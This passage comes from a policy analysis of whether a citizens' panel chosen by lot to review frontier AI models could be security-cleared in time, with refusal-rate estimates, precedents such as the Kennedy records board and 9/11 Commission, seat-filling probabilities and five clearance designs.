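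The number of naturalized citizens is a poor measure of foreign ties. It includes a woman who came from Ireland as a baby and has no relatives there, but leaves out a man born in Ohio whose wife calls her parents in China every week. Figures on how many citizens have close family abroad are harder to find, and the relative's country and job would matter more to an adjudicator than whether the applicant has family abroad at all.

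The felony estimate is for 2010 and comes from the sociologist Sarah Shannon and colleagues, who also estimated that about 3 percent of adults had been to prison. Guideline J also covers arrests and conduct that never led to a conviction, so more people than these estimates count would have something to explain, though for most it would be minor or long past.

### Psychological conditions

A count in DCSA (2024) should reassure most people drawn by lot who worry that therapy or a mental health diagnosis would disqualify them.

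| Defense Department adjudicative actions, 2012 to 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| All actions | 7,707,459 |
| Actions involving psychological issues | 142,336 |
| Refused or revoked for psychological and other concerns together | 1,165 |
| Refused or revoked for psychological concerns alone | 178 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the actions that raised a psychological issue ended in a refusal or revocation, and only about 1 in 800 did so on psychological grounds alone. Even the figure of 178 may be too high, because a separate DCSA article describes these people as having received a statement of reasons or a letter of determination, and some who received only the first may have kept their eligibility. DCSA says none of the refusals were solely for seeking care. Usually, the person had ignored medical advice or had clearly needed help and not sought it.

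Defense data obtained by Military Times also show that troops lose or fail to get clearances over psychological issues far less often than on other grounds, as Winkie (2023) reported in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*. Psychological conditions seem more common in the Energy Department's contested cases, where they made up 29 of the 202 concerns in fiscal 2023. But that count includes concerns that applicants later overcame, and it leaves out people with uncontested cases, who never reach a hearing.

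The DCSA count has the same weakness as the other rates, because it covers people who applied for or already held sensitive jobs. Psychological issues came up in only 1.8 percent of actions, whereas more than a fifth of adults have some mental illness in a given year, according to the federal drug survey. A random sample would include more people with severe, untreated conditions. Still, Guideline I would not keep most people with depression or anxiety from being cleared, and a sponsor should tell them so in the invitation.

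### The military's estimate of who can serve

A 2020 Defense Department study found that 77 percent of Americans aged 17 to 24 could not join the military without a waiver. If panelists qualified for clearances at the same rate, fewer than a quarter would be cleared.

The standards for military service differ from those for a clearance. The most common single reason young people were ineligible to serve was being overweight, which alone ruled out 11 percent. Medical or physical problems alone ruled out another 7 percent. These have little to do with keeping secrets. Drug and alcohol abuse, which alone ruled out 8 percent, is more relevant. Another 44 percent had more than one problem, so the total share with a drug or alcohol problem was higher.

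The study also covers only young people, who have had less time than older adults to run up debts, divorce or gain foreign in-laws, but are more likely to use drugs. Still, it suggests why the military's low refusal rate is a poor guide to the refusal rate in a lottery, since most young people could not have joined the military without a waiver.

### A low and a high estimate

The estimate below starts with citizens who have agreed to serve but have not yet seen the SF-86. It assumes they need a Secret clearance and counts anyone who gets one, however long that takes. Each percentage is an assumption, calculated by multiplying the share of people with a problem by a guess at the fraction of them adjudicators would refuse.

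| Reason for refusal | Favorable assumptions | Unfavorable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 4% (one in six people with debt in collection) | 10% (four in ten) |
| Drugs | 5% (three in ten past-month users) | 17% (all past-month users) |
| Foreign ties | 1% (one in ten naturalized citizens) | 4% (four in ten) |
| Criminal conduct | 2% (a quarter of people with felonies) | 6% (three quarters) |
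| Everything else, including false answers | 2% | 8% |
| Total, counting some people more than once | 14% | 45% |
| Refused, after allowing for overlap | 10% | 32% |
| **Cleared, among people who complete the form** | **90%** | **68%** |
| Decline to complete the form | 10% | 30% |
| **Cleared, among everyone who agreed to serve** | **81%** | **48%** |

The allowance for overlap comes from the 2017 Defense Security Service letter, in which 486 refusals cited 691 concerns, or about 1.4 each. Dividing the totals by 1.4 avoids counting a person with both a felony and unpaid debts twice. The overlap among the public could be larger or smaller, because those 486 people had all found an employer to sponsor them.

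The estimates in the favorable column are for a patient agency that would give Theo time to stop using cannabis, accept Denise's repayment plan for her hospital bills and approve most people with relatives in friendly countries. Those in the unfavorable column are for an agency that treats recent drug use as disqualifying and strictly applies the rule about resolving doubt against the applicant. The unfavorable denial rate of 32 percent is nearly four times the CIA's rate in 2015, which seems plausible for people whom no one has screened. The favorable rate of 10 percent is only slightly above the CIA's, so it may be too optimistic.

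The result depends most on how many people decline to fill out the form, and there is almost no evidence about that. In the unfavorable case, if 10 percent declined instead of 30, the share cleared would rise from 48 to 61 percent. Cutting refusals for drug use from 17 to 5 percent would raise it only to 54. People might decline because they have something to hide, because they don't want an investigator to call their boss, or because the form would take a weekend.

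The estimate treats declining and being refused as unrelated, which probably makes it too low. If everyone who declined would have been refused, 68 percent would still get a clearance under the unfavorable assumptions. Drawing from all adults instead of only citizens would lower every result by a little under a tenth.

To fill 40 seats, a sponsor would therefore need to start with about 50 willing citizens under the favorable assumptions and 84 under the unfavorable ones. It could replace the people who dropped out, but finding similar replacements would be hard, so a full panel could still differ noticeably from the public.

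Before any real draw, a sponsor could narrow the range by asking several hundred randomly chosen citizens to answer the main SF-86 questions anonymously and say whether they would complete the real form. Experienced adjudicators would then judge the answers. People might be more candid than on a signed form, and the adjudicators would have no investigation, but the results would still be better evidence than any refusal rate the government has published.

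## Private citizens cleared for temporary public bodies

Congress has several times created a temporary body of people from outside government and asked agencies to clear them quickly. The two best-documented cases are the board that opened the Kennedy assassination records in the 1990s and the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Neither had members chosen by lot, but both show how long clearances took when the law called for speed and what members could do while they waited.

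### The Kennedy records board

The Assassination Records Review Board decided which secret government records about President Kennedy's assassination the public could see. The *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992* required the board's five members to be "impartial private citizens" who did not work for the government and had never taken part in an official investigation of the assassination. Each member needed a high national reputation in their field, and the board had to include at least one historian and one lawyer. The President had to consider names put forward by four professional associations.

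A lottery is also meant partly to keep out insiders. But the other rules produced a group of accomplished professionals, who are less likely than the public to have unpaid debts or a recent criminal record.

Under the Act, nominees were to receive their clearances "in an accelerated manner subject to the standard procedures", and they had to qualify for them before a Senate committee could consider their nominations. According to the final report of the Assassination Records Review Board, President Clinton nominated the members in September 1993, and they took office on April 11, 1994. If the investigations began at nomination, the clearances took at most about seven months, and probably less, because the Senate's hearings and votes fell in the same period. This limit is rough because the White House could have begun the checks before it announced the names.

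All five nominees took office, so the government refused none of them. This is only weak evidence that candidates pass easily, because the White House could look into them privately and drop anyone whose background might cause problems before nominating them.

Clearing members before confirmation ensured that every member could read the board's documents, but it left the seats empty in the meantime. Congress had expected the board to start in January 1993. Most of the 15-month delay came from late nominations, not clearances. President Bush left office without nominating anyone, and Clinton took eight months to do so. Congress passed a second law in 1994 to reset the board's time limit.

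### The board's staff

Clearing the members was easier than assembling a cleared staff. The board needed up to 30 staff, all with Top Secret clearances, and the Act barred it from hiring current federal employees, who were the most likely to have clearances already.

On July 12, 1994, the members voted to offer David Marwell the job of executive director, and he started in August. In a letter to the Office of Personnel Management, Marwell (1995) certified that he had received his Top Secret clearance on October 20, 100 days after the vote. A second employee received hers on November 22. The FBI had investigated both.

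The Assassination Records Review Board's *FY 1995 Report* describes the clearance process as "extremely unpredictable and time consuming" and dates the arrival of a "critical mass" of cleared staff to May 1995. The board began reviewing documents in June, almost 14 months after the members took office. The final report gives an earlier date, the beginning of 1995. The annual report is probably more reliable, because the board wrote it closer to the events and its list of meetings shows the first formal votes to release records on June 6 and 7. The members had done a preliminary review of some records in January and May, which may explain the difference.

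Clearances explain only part of the 14 months. Congress did not give the board its own funding until October 1994, and the board could not move into an office suitable for storing classified documents until March 1995. If every employee had arrived with a clearance, the review might have started in March or April instead of June. A panel of 40 citizens would have the same problem finding an office, because even people with clearances can't read secret documents in an ordinary conference room.

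The board's files also show how long some employees waited for a decision after their investigations ended. Marwell (1995) recorded both dates in five memoranda titled *Clearance Adjudication*.

| Investigation finished | Top Secret clearance granted | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| February 14, 1995 | April 6 | 51 |
| March 20 | April 6 | 17 |
| May 1 | June 20 | 50 |
| May 8 | June 20 | 43 |
| June 1 | June 20 | 19 |

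The average was 36 days, compared with the 126 days that adjudication recently took for contractors' Top Secret clearances. Marwell signed all five memoranda on two dates, so some finished files may have waited for the next batch. All five cases are approvals. The memoranda don't give the dates the investigations began, so the total wait can't be calculated from them.

The Justice Department's personnel security staff recommended approval, but the board itself granted the clearances. This meant that an independent body decided who could be trusted with FBI and CIA secrets, at least at the Top Secret level. But *Proposed Security Education Program* (Shycoff, 1996), a staff memorandum on security training, notes that employees received their clearance for compartmented access from the CIA, whose records the board was reviewing.

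### Ordering a fast investigation

The board often did not get the fast investigations it asked for. As it prepared to close in September 1998, Tracy Shycoff, its associate director for administration, complained to the Office of Personnel Management. The board had always requested 35-day investigations, she wrote, but the last few had taken several months, some as long as six. She was trying to hire summer employees who would all need Top Secret clearances, and any delay would prevent them from working there before the board shut down. A panelist with a six-month term would face much the same risk.

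Her letter accompanied the papers of one applicant who had filled out her SF-86 in great detail and attached extra documents to help the investigator. Applicants and sponsors can prepare thorough paperwork, but they can't make an investigator start sooner. The 35 days the board requested would still be fast today, when the average Top Secret investigation takes 82 days.

### What the board did while it waited

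The board did much useful work that did not require cleared staff. Employees studied the assassination and the agencies involved while they waited for clearances. The members held public hearings, heard from the National Archives and drafted a definition of "assassination record", which determined how much material agencies would have to hand over. They published the draft for comment in February 1995 and adopted a final version in May, before the full review began.

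In its *Review Board Recommendations*, the board wrote that a slow start was necessary because its five members, private citizens with no prior involvement in the subject, needed time to learn it and to build trust with the agencies' reviewers. People drawn by lot would have even more to learn about AI, and they could use part of the wait for clearances to do so.

The board called the ban on hiring current federal employees "unduly restrictive" and blamed it for costly and slow security checks on most of its staff. It advised future declassification bodies to avoid such a ban.

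That advice could make an oversight panel less independent. Staff who already hold clearances could start reading on the first day, but many would come from the agencies under review and might expect to go back. The board itself credited its independence partly to having staff who answered only to it. A panel could perhaps borrow cleared staff from agencies it doesn't oversee, and replace them as its own employees receive clearances.

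### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 through *Public Law 107-306*, which has a section on clearances for members and staff. The law required the ten members to be "prominent United States citizens" with experience in fields such as intelligence, law enforcement and foreign affairs. They included two former governors, two former senators, a former Navy secretary and a former deputy attorney general. They had until the end of May 2004 to report.

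Lee Hamilton, the vice chairman, said that only three of them had clearances by the end of February 2003 and that the White House was working to speed up the rest (reported in OODA Loop, 2003).

Slade Gorton was one of those still waiting, though he had spent many years in the Senate, including two on its Intelligence Committee. He had joined the commission in December. *Gorton still hasn't received security clearance* (Fryer, 2003), published in the Seattle Times on March 12, reported that the panel was at a standstill while the FBI completed its checks. Gorton could not read the classified findings of Congress's earlier inquiry into the attacks. An FBI spokeswoman said a Top Secret clearance typically took about ten months, though it could go faster for people who had held one before. Hamilton found it "kind of astounding" that someone like Gorton could not get immediate clearance.

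Gorton's case is a little less astounding because senators need no clearance, so the FBI may have had no recent investigation to reuse when he returned to private life. In that respect he was closer to a randomly chosen citizen than his career suggests.

By then he had waited about three of the 18 months that Congress had given the commission. In its *First Interim Report*, issued on July 8, 2003, the commission said that its staff of more than 60 "now has the necessary security clearances" and credited the administration with expediting the process for commissioners and staff. The report gives no clearance dates for individuals. Work on classified material had begun earlier, because the chairman, Thomas Kean, told a public hearing in May that the commission was examining very sensitive documents.

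The commission lost two leaders in its first weeks, but not over clearances. Henry Kissinger resigned as chairman after complaints about possible conflicts of interest, and George Mitchell withdrew as vice chairman after suggestions that he should cut ties with his law firm. No report describes a refused clearance. A randomly chosen panel would have fewer members with famous clients, but some would own shares in AI companies or work for their customers, so a sponsor would have to check for these conflicts too.

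### Cleared but still unable to read

Hamilton said in February that getting the material compiled by the congressional inquiry was "no easy task", even for commissioners who had clearances. According to the transcript of the May session, *Hearing of the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (2003), Senator John McCain complained that officials had until recently denied commissioners the inquiry's report. They had refused it even to Timothy Roemer, a commissioner who had helped write it as a member of Congress. McCain said the commission had been "stuck in the quicksand" of negotiations over a document it should have received at the start.

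Gorton blamed the delay on clearances, and McCain blamed it on access. Both could have been right, since a commissioner needed both a clearance and access to read the report. Clearing everyone in January might therefore have saved less time than the March delay suggests.

By July the disputes were over other records. The commission had sent 44 sets of document requests and 26 requests for briefings to 16 agencies, and most of the documents it needed had not arrived. It described its problems with the Defense Department as "particularly serious". It also objected to the administration's insistence that agency representatives sit in on interviews with serving officials. A panel of unknown citizens could expect at least as much trouble as a commission with two former governors and the President's public support, which strengthens the case for writing the panel's need to know into law.

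### A recent commission of experts

The Afghanistan War Commission, which is studying two decades of American decisions in that war, has 16 members, all with significant national security expertise. The evidence about its clearances is much less precise than for the earlier bodies. In August 2024, a year after the commission's official launch, its spokesman declined to say how many commissioners and staff still needed clearances, according to Military Times' *Afghanistan War Commission seeks better resources for daunting task* (2024). His answer suggests that some people were still waiting, but it is unclear whether they were commissioners or recently hired staff.

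The commission was supposed to deliver its final report in August 2026 but published another interim report that month. The interim report described 47 days of government shutdowns, a painstaking process of obtaining documents, and a war with Iran that had forced the commission to postpone meetings abroad. These obstacles would remain even if members had their clearances on the first day. A shutdown can also slow the clearances themselves, as it did for the linguist with family in Iraq.

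### What a duty to expedite accomplishes

Congress still uses similar language when it creates such bodies. For commissions that investigate spaceflight accidents, the U.S. Code's *Security clearances for Commission members and staff* requires agencies to cooperate in "expeditiously" providing clearances "to the extent possible pursuant to existing procedures and requirements". Like the Kennedy records law, it calls for speed within the ordinary process. Neither provision sets a deadline or specifies what happens if an agency is slow.

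Such a clause may still help. A sponsor can cite it when asking investigators to move a case up the queue, and it shows officials that Congress is paying attention. In 2003 the White House also pressed the FBI, and the 9/11 commissioners seem to have been cleared faster than the ten months the FBI called typical. But most of them had held clearances before, so it is hard to know how much the pressure helped.

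Moving cases up the queue works well for ten people because it barely delays anyone else. It would probably work for 40 panelists too, since DCSA has more than 100,000 open investigations. But it does not change what counts as a disqualifying problem, so Mei, the pharmacist with parents in China, might only be refused sooner.

A stronger law could set a deadline for clearances and require the agency to explain any missed deadline to Congress. It could also start each member's term at clearance rather than at appointment. The Kennedy board and the 9/11 Commission both lost working time because their time limits were already running while people waited for clearance.

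### Draftees and Norway's oversight committee

The closest American precedent for clearing people chosen by lot is the military draft. In December 1969, officials drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which they would call up young men during the Vietnam War. Some draftees went into jobs that required clearances.

The draft still differs from a panel because the armed forces could choose which draftees to put in cleared jobs. They had already turned away men who failed medical and mental tests, and many others had deferments. If a clerk's position required a clearance and one man had a criminal record, the Army could give the job to someone else and send him to drive a truck. A panel has only one kind of seat, so it can't reassign a member who is refused a clearance. Even a low refusal rate among draftees in cleared jobs would therefore be weak evidence of how many of the men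 whose birth dates came up could have been cleared.

Norway's parliament elects a seven-person committee to oversee the country's intelligence and security services. Members may not be sitting legislators and do not have to be specialists, but they need the highest level of clearance. The committee has operated since the 1990s, so a democracy can evidently let a small group of nonspecialists inspect its secret services permanently.

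But the Norwegian parliament chooses these people, and the parties can avoid nominating anyone who seems unlikely to pass. Members also serve for years, so a wait of several months takes up only a small part of their term.

### How much carries over to a lottery

These cases provide almost no evidence of how many randomly chosen people would fail. The Kennedy board and the 9/11 Commission had 15 members between them, with no known refusals. If adjudicators refused 10 percent of the public, everyone in a random group of 15 would still pass about one time in five. At a refusal rate of 18 percent, everyone would pass about one time in 20. Presidents and congressional leaders had also chosen these 15 for their reputations, knowing that they would need clearances, so they were not a random sample.

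The evidence about time is somewhat better, though mixed. Eminent people usually have officials pushing their cases along, and many have been investigated before. But they also tend to have long careers, many business associates and years of foreign travel, which investigators have to check. A 33-year-old cook who has never left the country could have a much shorter file than a former senator. Investigations have also changed. The government-wide average for a Top Secret clearance was 148 days in early 2026, about half of what the FBI called typical in 2003.

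The Kennedy board's employees are probably a better guide to a randomly selected panel than any of the commissioners. There were nearly 30 of them, close to the size of a 40-seat panel. They came from outside the government, and most were not famous. The board did not have enough cleared staff until nine months after its executive director started, although hiring and office space caused part of that delay. Unlike randomly selected panelists, the employees had applied for jobs that required a clearance, and the board had picked them from other applicants.

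The board's legal structure would be easier to copy, because it did not depend on who the members were. As an independent agency, the board could grant Top Secret clearances to its own staff after outside investigators checked them. If Congress gave a panel's administrative office the same power, the agencies being overseen would no longer decide who could serve, at least for ordinary Secret and Top Secret material. They could still control access to compartmented information, as the CIA did for the board's staff, and that may include some of the most important evidence about advanced AI.

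## Whether a panel drawn by lot could be cleared in time

The argument that a randomly chosen panel could not be cleared in time has three premises:

1. The panel must see classified material to do its job.
2. It must finish that job sooner than the government can clear its members.
3. No faster way of giving them access is acceptable.

If all three are true, the idea fails under current rules. Whether they are true depends mostly on what the panel is for and how long its members serve.

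### What the panel would need to read

The best evidence about which AI secrets are classified is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 requires several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

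Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models is also classified. The order does not classify the framework for how companies and the government work together, but the White House chose not to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

A panel would therefore meet several kinds of secrecy, and only some of them involve clearances.

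| Material | Status | What a panelist would need |
|---|---|---|
| The government's cyber benchmarks, and probably the results | Classified | Eligibility, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know |
| The threshold for covered models | Classified | The same |
| The framework for companies | Unpublished | A copy from the White House |
| The model during the review | Company property | The company's consent, or a law that compels access |
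| The company's own safety tests | Company secrets | The same |

Even a cleared panel may have trouble seeing company secrets. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework calls for keeping models in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them. A company could insist on keeping panel members out of that environment, whatever clearances they held. In principle, the company and the government could name the panel a trusted partner, which might let members try the model early without clearances. But the order created that status to promote secure innovation and protect infrastructure, and the government has published no criteria for it.

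Audits may soon produce more unclassified evidence about AI companies. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A panel with a right to read the auditors' reports could learn a good deal about the companies without security clearances.

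### Which jobs require classified material

Supporters of citizen panels on AI mostly have in mind work that needs little or no classified information. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that people chosen by lot should help shape how society develops and uses AI, because the choices are political as well as technical. It has no active project on the subject.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions", the documents that describe the values and rules a company trains its models to follow. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. AI companies, research groups and public petitions would supply the candidate constitutions, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's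 main office for testing AI models, would analyze them. The council could probably work from unclassified documents, although CAISI might sometimes have a classified reason for advising against a candidate constitution.

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterward whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialized knowledge. Xiyue thinks officials should act in an emergency within limits that an assembly helped set in advance.

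On this view, the panel's first job does not require classified material. Reviewing past conduct might, because records of what officials knew could be classified, but a review can wait several months for clearances. A panel would clearly need classified material only if its job were to check the government's judgment of a particular model before release.

There is a good argument for outside review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. A panel that received only an official summary would be relying on the people it was supposed to check. But the paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. Cleared agencies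 would still make the final decision. Forty citizens are unlikely to notice a flaw in a hacking benchmark that the laboratory missed, but they might notice that officials had ignored the laboratory's warning if they could read it.

Clearances might not be the slowest part of giving such a panel access to classified material. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) writes that using classified intelligence and weapons expertise to evaluate models requires clearances, data-sharing arrangements and interagency cooperation that do not yet exist "in usable form". If the agencies can't yet share this material with one another, they will probably receive it before a citizens' panel does.

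### The 30-day review and the length of a term

The government cannot clear a panel within the 30-day review. In early 2026, clearances across the government took an average of 85 days for Secret and 148 for Top Secret, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The government's goals are 40 and 75 days, so even if every agency met them, a panel chosen when a model arrived would not be cleared before the review ended.

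Real decisions can be faster still. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The new framework did not yet exist. Officials have since encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves little time for anyone to change a decision.

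But members of a standing panel would be cleared once rather than for each model, and would then be available for every review during their term. Whether the wait is acceptable depends on how much of the term it takes up, and existing citizens' bodies give an idea of how long terms can be.

The best-documented standing body is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium. Its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council by law in 2019 (Chwalisz 2019, *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*). Eight of the council's 24 members leave every six months, and OIDP, an international network for participatory democracy, gives the term as 18 months. The council chooses topics for temporary assemblies of about 50 people, which meet for three weekends over three or four months. Paris and Brussels also have standing assemblies, which draw new members roughly once a year. These bodies show how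 long citizens will serve, but none handles national security secrets, so they provide no evidence of how long citizens would wait for a clearance.

| Body | Term | Share of term lost to an 85-day Secret wait | Share lost to a 148-day Top Secret wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary assembly in Ostbelgien | 3 to 4 months | 70% to 93% | All of it |
| Six-month panel | 6 months | 46% | 81% |
| Yearly assembly | 12 months | 23% | 41% |
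| Ostbelgien's permanent council | 18 months | 16% | 27% |
| Frazier's proposed council | 2 years | 12% | 20% |

The premise that clearance takes too long is true, or close to it, for a panel that sits for six months or less. If the term is 18 months or more, the average wait is an inconvenience, and members could spend part of it learning the subject. Frazier's council would begin with a three-month briefing on AI, slightly longer than the average wait for a Secret clearance.

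Staggered terms help even more. If a panel copied Ostbelgien's rotation, 16 of the 24 members would already have clearances whenever a new group of eight joined. If the sponsor drew each group six months early, most of the newcomers would have theirs too. Delays would then mainly affect the first group, which would have no cleared colleagues to do the classified work while it waited.

The law also affects how much a late answer matters. Under the current order, a panel could not hold up a release, because section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, argues that the system is voluntary in name only. Ten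 days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a stronger law. Khan explains that OpenAI's version would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let a company go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. Anthropic's would let the government block a deployment or reverse it later. A panel that reached its view in week ten would be too late under OpenAI's version, but it could still get a dangerous model withdrawn under Anthropic's.

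### The chance that every seat is filled

Average clearance times understate the delay for a panel that cannot start until every member is cleared, because it has to wait for the slowest case. If F(t) is the share of applicants who have a clearance t days after they start, and cases are independent, the chance that all N members of a panel have clearances by day t is F(t)^N.

| Share of applicants cleared by the deadline | 12 seats | 24 seats | 40 seats | 100 seats |
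|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 0.5% | 0.01% | Almost nil |
| 90% | 28% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 54% | 29% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 89% | 79% | 67% | 37% |

If 90 percent of applicants have a clearance by the deadline, a panel of 12 has about a 28 percent chance of having every member cleared, and a panel of 100 has about a 1 in 38,000 chance. To give the panel of 100 an even chance, the government would need to clear 99.3 percent of applicants by the deadline.

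Waiting longer would not solve this, because F(t) levels off below 100 percent, at the share of people who would ever be cleared. The favorable estimate of that share is 90 percent for randomly chosen citizens who complete the form. Without reserves, a panel of 100 would almost certainly never be full.

The formula is a little too pessimistic because it treats the members' cases as independent, while a government shutdown or a growing backlog delays everyone at once. In the extreme case, where all 12 members succeed or fail together, a 90 percent chance for each member is also a 90 percent chance for the panel. Shared delays make a full panel more likely than the table shows, but they also raise the risk that almost nobody is ready by the deadline. Most refusals and many delays come from the person's own history, so the formula is probably closer to the truth than the extreme case.

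An organizer can avoid most of this problem by letting the panel start before every member is cleared. If 90 percent of applicants have a clearance by the deadline, the chance that at least 10 of 12 members do is 89 percent. For a panel of 100 that can start with 85, the chance is 96 percent. Courts and legislatures routinely work with quorums, and a panel's founding law could allow the same. However, the absent members would not be a random subset of the panel.

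### Invitations, reserves and cost

Suppose a sponsor recruits enough willing citizens to have a 95 percent chance of getting 100 cleared members by the deadline. The calculation below uses the earlier estimates that 48 to 81 percent of citizens who agree to serve would eventually get a Secret clearance. It also uses a guess, which a trial could replace, that 80 percent of those clearances would arrive by the deadline. The number of invitations is based on a 3 percent acceptance rate, since rates for citizens' assemblies are often only a few percent.

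| | Favorable assumptions | Unfavorable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Willing citizens who are eventually cleared | 81% | 48% |
| Willing citizens needed, with no deadline | 133 | 234 |
| Willing citizens needed, with the deadline | 170 | 295 |
| Invitations | 5,700 | 9,800 |
| Investigations, after some people decline the form | 153 | 207 |
| Cost at $500 each (Secret) | $77,000 | $104,000 |
| Cost at $6,000 each (Top Secret) | $918,000 | $1.24 million |

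The sponsor would therefore start with 70 to 195 more people than it has seats. The two prices are assumptions, close to what DCSA charged agencies in the early 2020s, and current prices may be higher. The Top Secret figures are also probably too low because they use the pass rate expected at the Secret level.

The number of invitations is also a minimum. People who accept tend to differ from those who don't, so organizers need extra volunteers to match the population by age, sex and region. To get three volunteers for each person they drew, they would have to send between 17,000 and 29,500 letters.

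The main obstacle is time, and a sponsor can't shorten the process much by spending more on each case. Clearing the panel would cost little compared with paying its members. If the 100 members each received $50,000 a year for two years, their pay would total $10 million, eight times the highest figure in the table. The extra work for investigators would also be small, since 207 cases are less than 0.2 percent of DCSA's open inventory.

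### Five ways to get a panel cleared

If the panel needs classified material and has a short deadline, whether it could work depends on whether a faster route than the ordinary clearance process is acceptable. A President could order immediate access, as Trump did for White House staff in January 2025, but most designs that a sponsor could defend in public use that process in some form.

| Design | Typical wait after members take their seats | Classified material they could read |
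|---|---|---|
| Clear members after selection | 3 to 5 months, and longer for the slowest | Up to the level of their clearance |
| Clear a reserve pool in advance | None for most members | The same |
| Use interim clearances | Perhaps a few weeks | Ordinary Secret or Top Secret, with exceptions |
| Require Secret instead of Top Secret | About 3 months | Secret and below |
| Clear a subgroup | Until enough members have clearances | Everything for the subgroup, nothing for the rest |

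#### Clearing members after selection

This is the simplest design and the fairest to the people involved, because the government investigates only those who have a seat. But waiting for clearance uses up their term. Some could wait much longer than average, since about four people on a panel of 40 would fall into the slowest tenth of cases.

The law could start each member's term when their clearance is granted, so that a slow investigation would delay their service without shortening it. This would work reasonably well for a two-year council with a three-month briefing, if the council could begin once a quorum had been cleared. It would not work for a panel convened in response to a particular model.

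#### Clearing a reserve pool in advance

A sponsor could instead hold the draw months early and fill seats from those who have since been cleared. But agencies may request eligibility only for a foreseeable need, and people would go through an investigation for a seat they may never get.

The pool can be much smaller than the several thousand people in this objection. Suppose a panel of 24 replaces eight members every six months, as in Ostbelgien. To have a 95 percent chance of eight cleared replacements, the sponsor would need to start with 13 willing citizens under the favorable assumptions or 24 under the unfavorable ones. That is at most three people per seat, and the sponsor knows in advance when each seat will become vacant. An agency lawyer should find it much easier to call this a foreseeable need than a standing list of several thousand.

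Ostbelgien's council members come from people who have already taken part in a citizens' assembly, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. An American sponsor could similarly seat everyone in the pool on an unclassified AI assembly while they wait for clearance, then draw the panel from those who receive it. The panelists would already know the subject, and those not drawn would still have done something useful.

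This is probably the best of the five designs for a standing panel, because it is the only one that lets most members read everything they need on their first day without lowering the standard. It helps the first panel only if the sponsor begins six months or more before that panel opens.

#### Using interim clearances

An interim clearance is the only ordinary route that could fit inside a 30-day review, since a simple case may take 5 to 10 days. The security objection is that early checks rely on the applicant's honesty, so panelists could read secrets before the government found problems in their backgrounds.

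A sponsor could check local police records, supervise the reading room, and limit the damage from a leak by giving panelists with interim clearances only the reports they needed for the model under review. A panelist who read three test summaries and took no notes home could reveal much less than a contractor with a year's access to a classified network. None of these measures would stop a panelist from remembering an important sentence and repeating it, so officials might still refuse to show the panel the most dangerous results.

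The opposite objection is that interim clearances exclude many ordinary people, who cannot appeal. Even if members of the public received them at the 2017 contractor rate of about 86 percent, there would be only a 16 percent chance that all 12 members of a panel would get one. The public's actual rate would almost certainly be lower. Interim clearances therefore seem acceptable for starting a new panel, with seats held for the members still waiting, but less acceptable as its permanent basis.

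The Director of National Intelligence sets government-wide policy on eligibility and interim clearances, so that office could write a fairer procedure for panelists. But the current director, Jay Clayton, has a conflict of interest because he also chairs the White House's AI task force, according to Stan, and a panel might have to review the task force's work.

#### Requiring Secret instead of Top Secret

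Lowering the clearance level would cut the average wait from 148 days to 85 and the assumed price of each investigation by more than 90 percent. But the panel might then be unable to see the evidence that matters. The order does not specify a classification level for its cyber benchmarks, and since the NSA director runs the process, some of the results could well be Top Secret or compartmented.

One answer is to have the testers write a Secret version of each assessment. The panel would usually need to know how capable the model was and how confident the testers were, but not which unpatched flaw in which foreign network they had used to test it. Those details are likely to be more sensitive. But the agency would decide what to leave out, and a panel without the full report could not tell whether the agency had done so honestly.

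#### Clearing a subgroup

A large panel could send whichever members are cleared to read the classified material and report back. If each member of a 100-person panel had an independent 20 percent chance of being cleared by a given day, the chance that at least 12 were cleared would be about 99 percent. If the panel needed 12 particular members, the chance that all of them were cleared would be only 28 percent, even if each had a 90 percent chance.

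When the 12 came back, their nondisclosure agreements would prevent them from telling the other 88 what they had read. This would divide the panel, because the 88 would have to trust the 12. If the 12 said a model was too dangerous to release, the rest could not be told why. Officials who wanted a particular result would also have fewer people to persuade.

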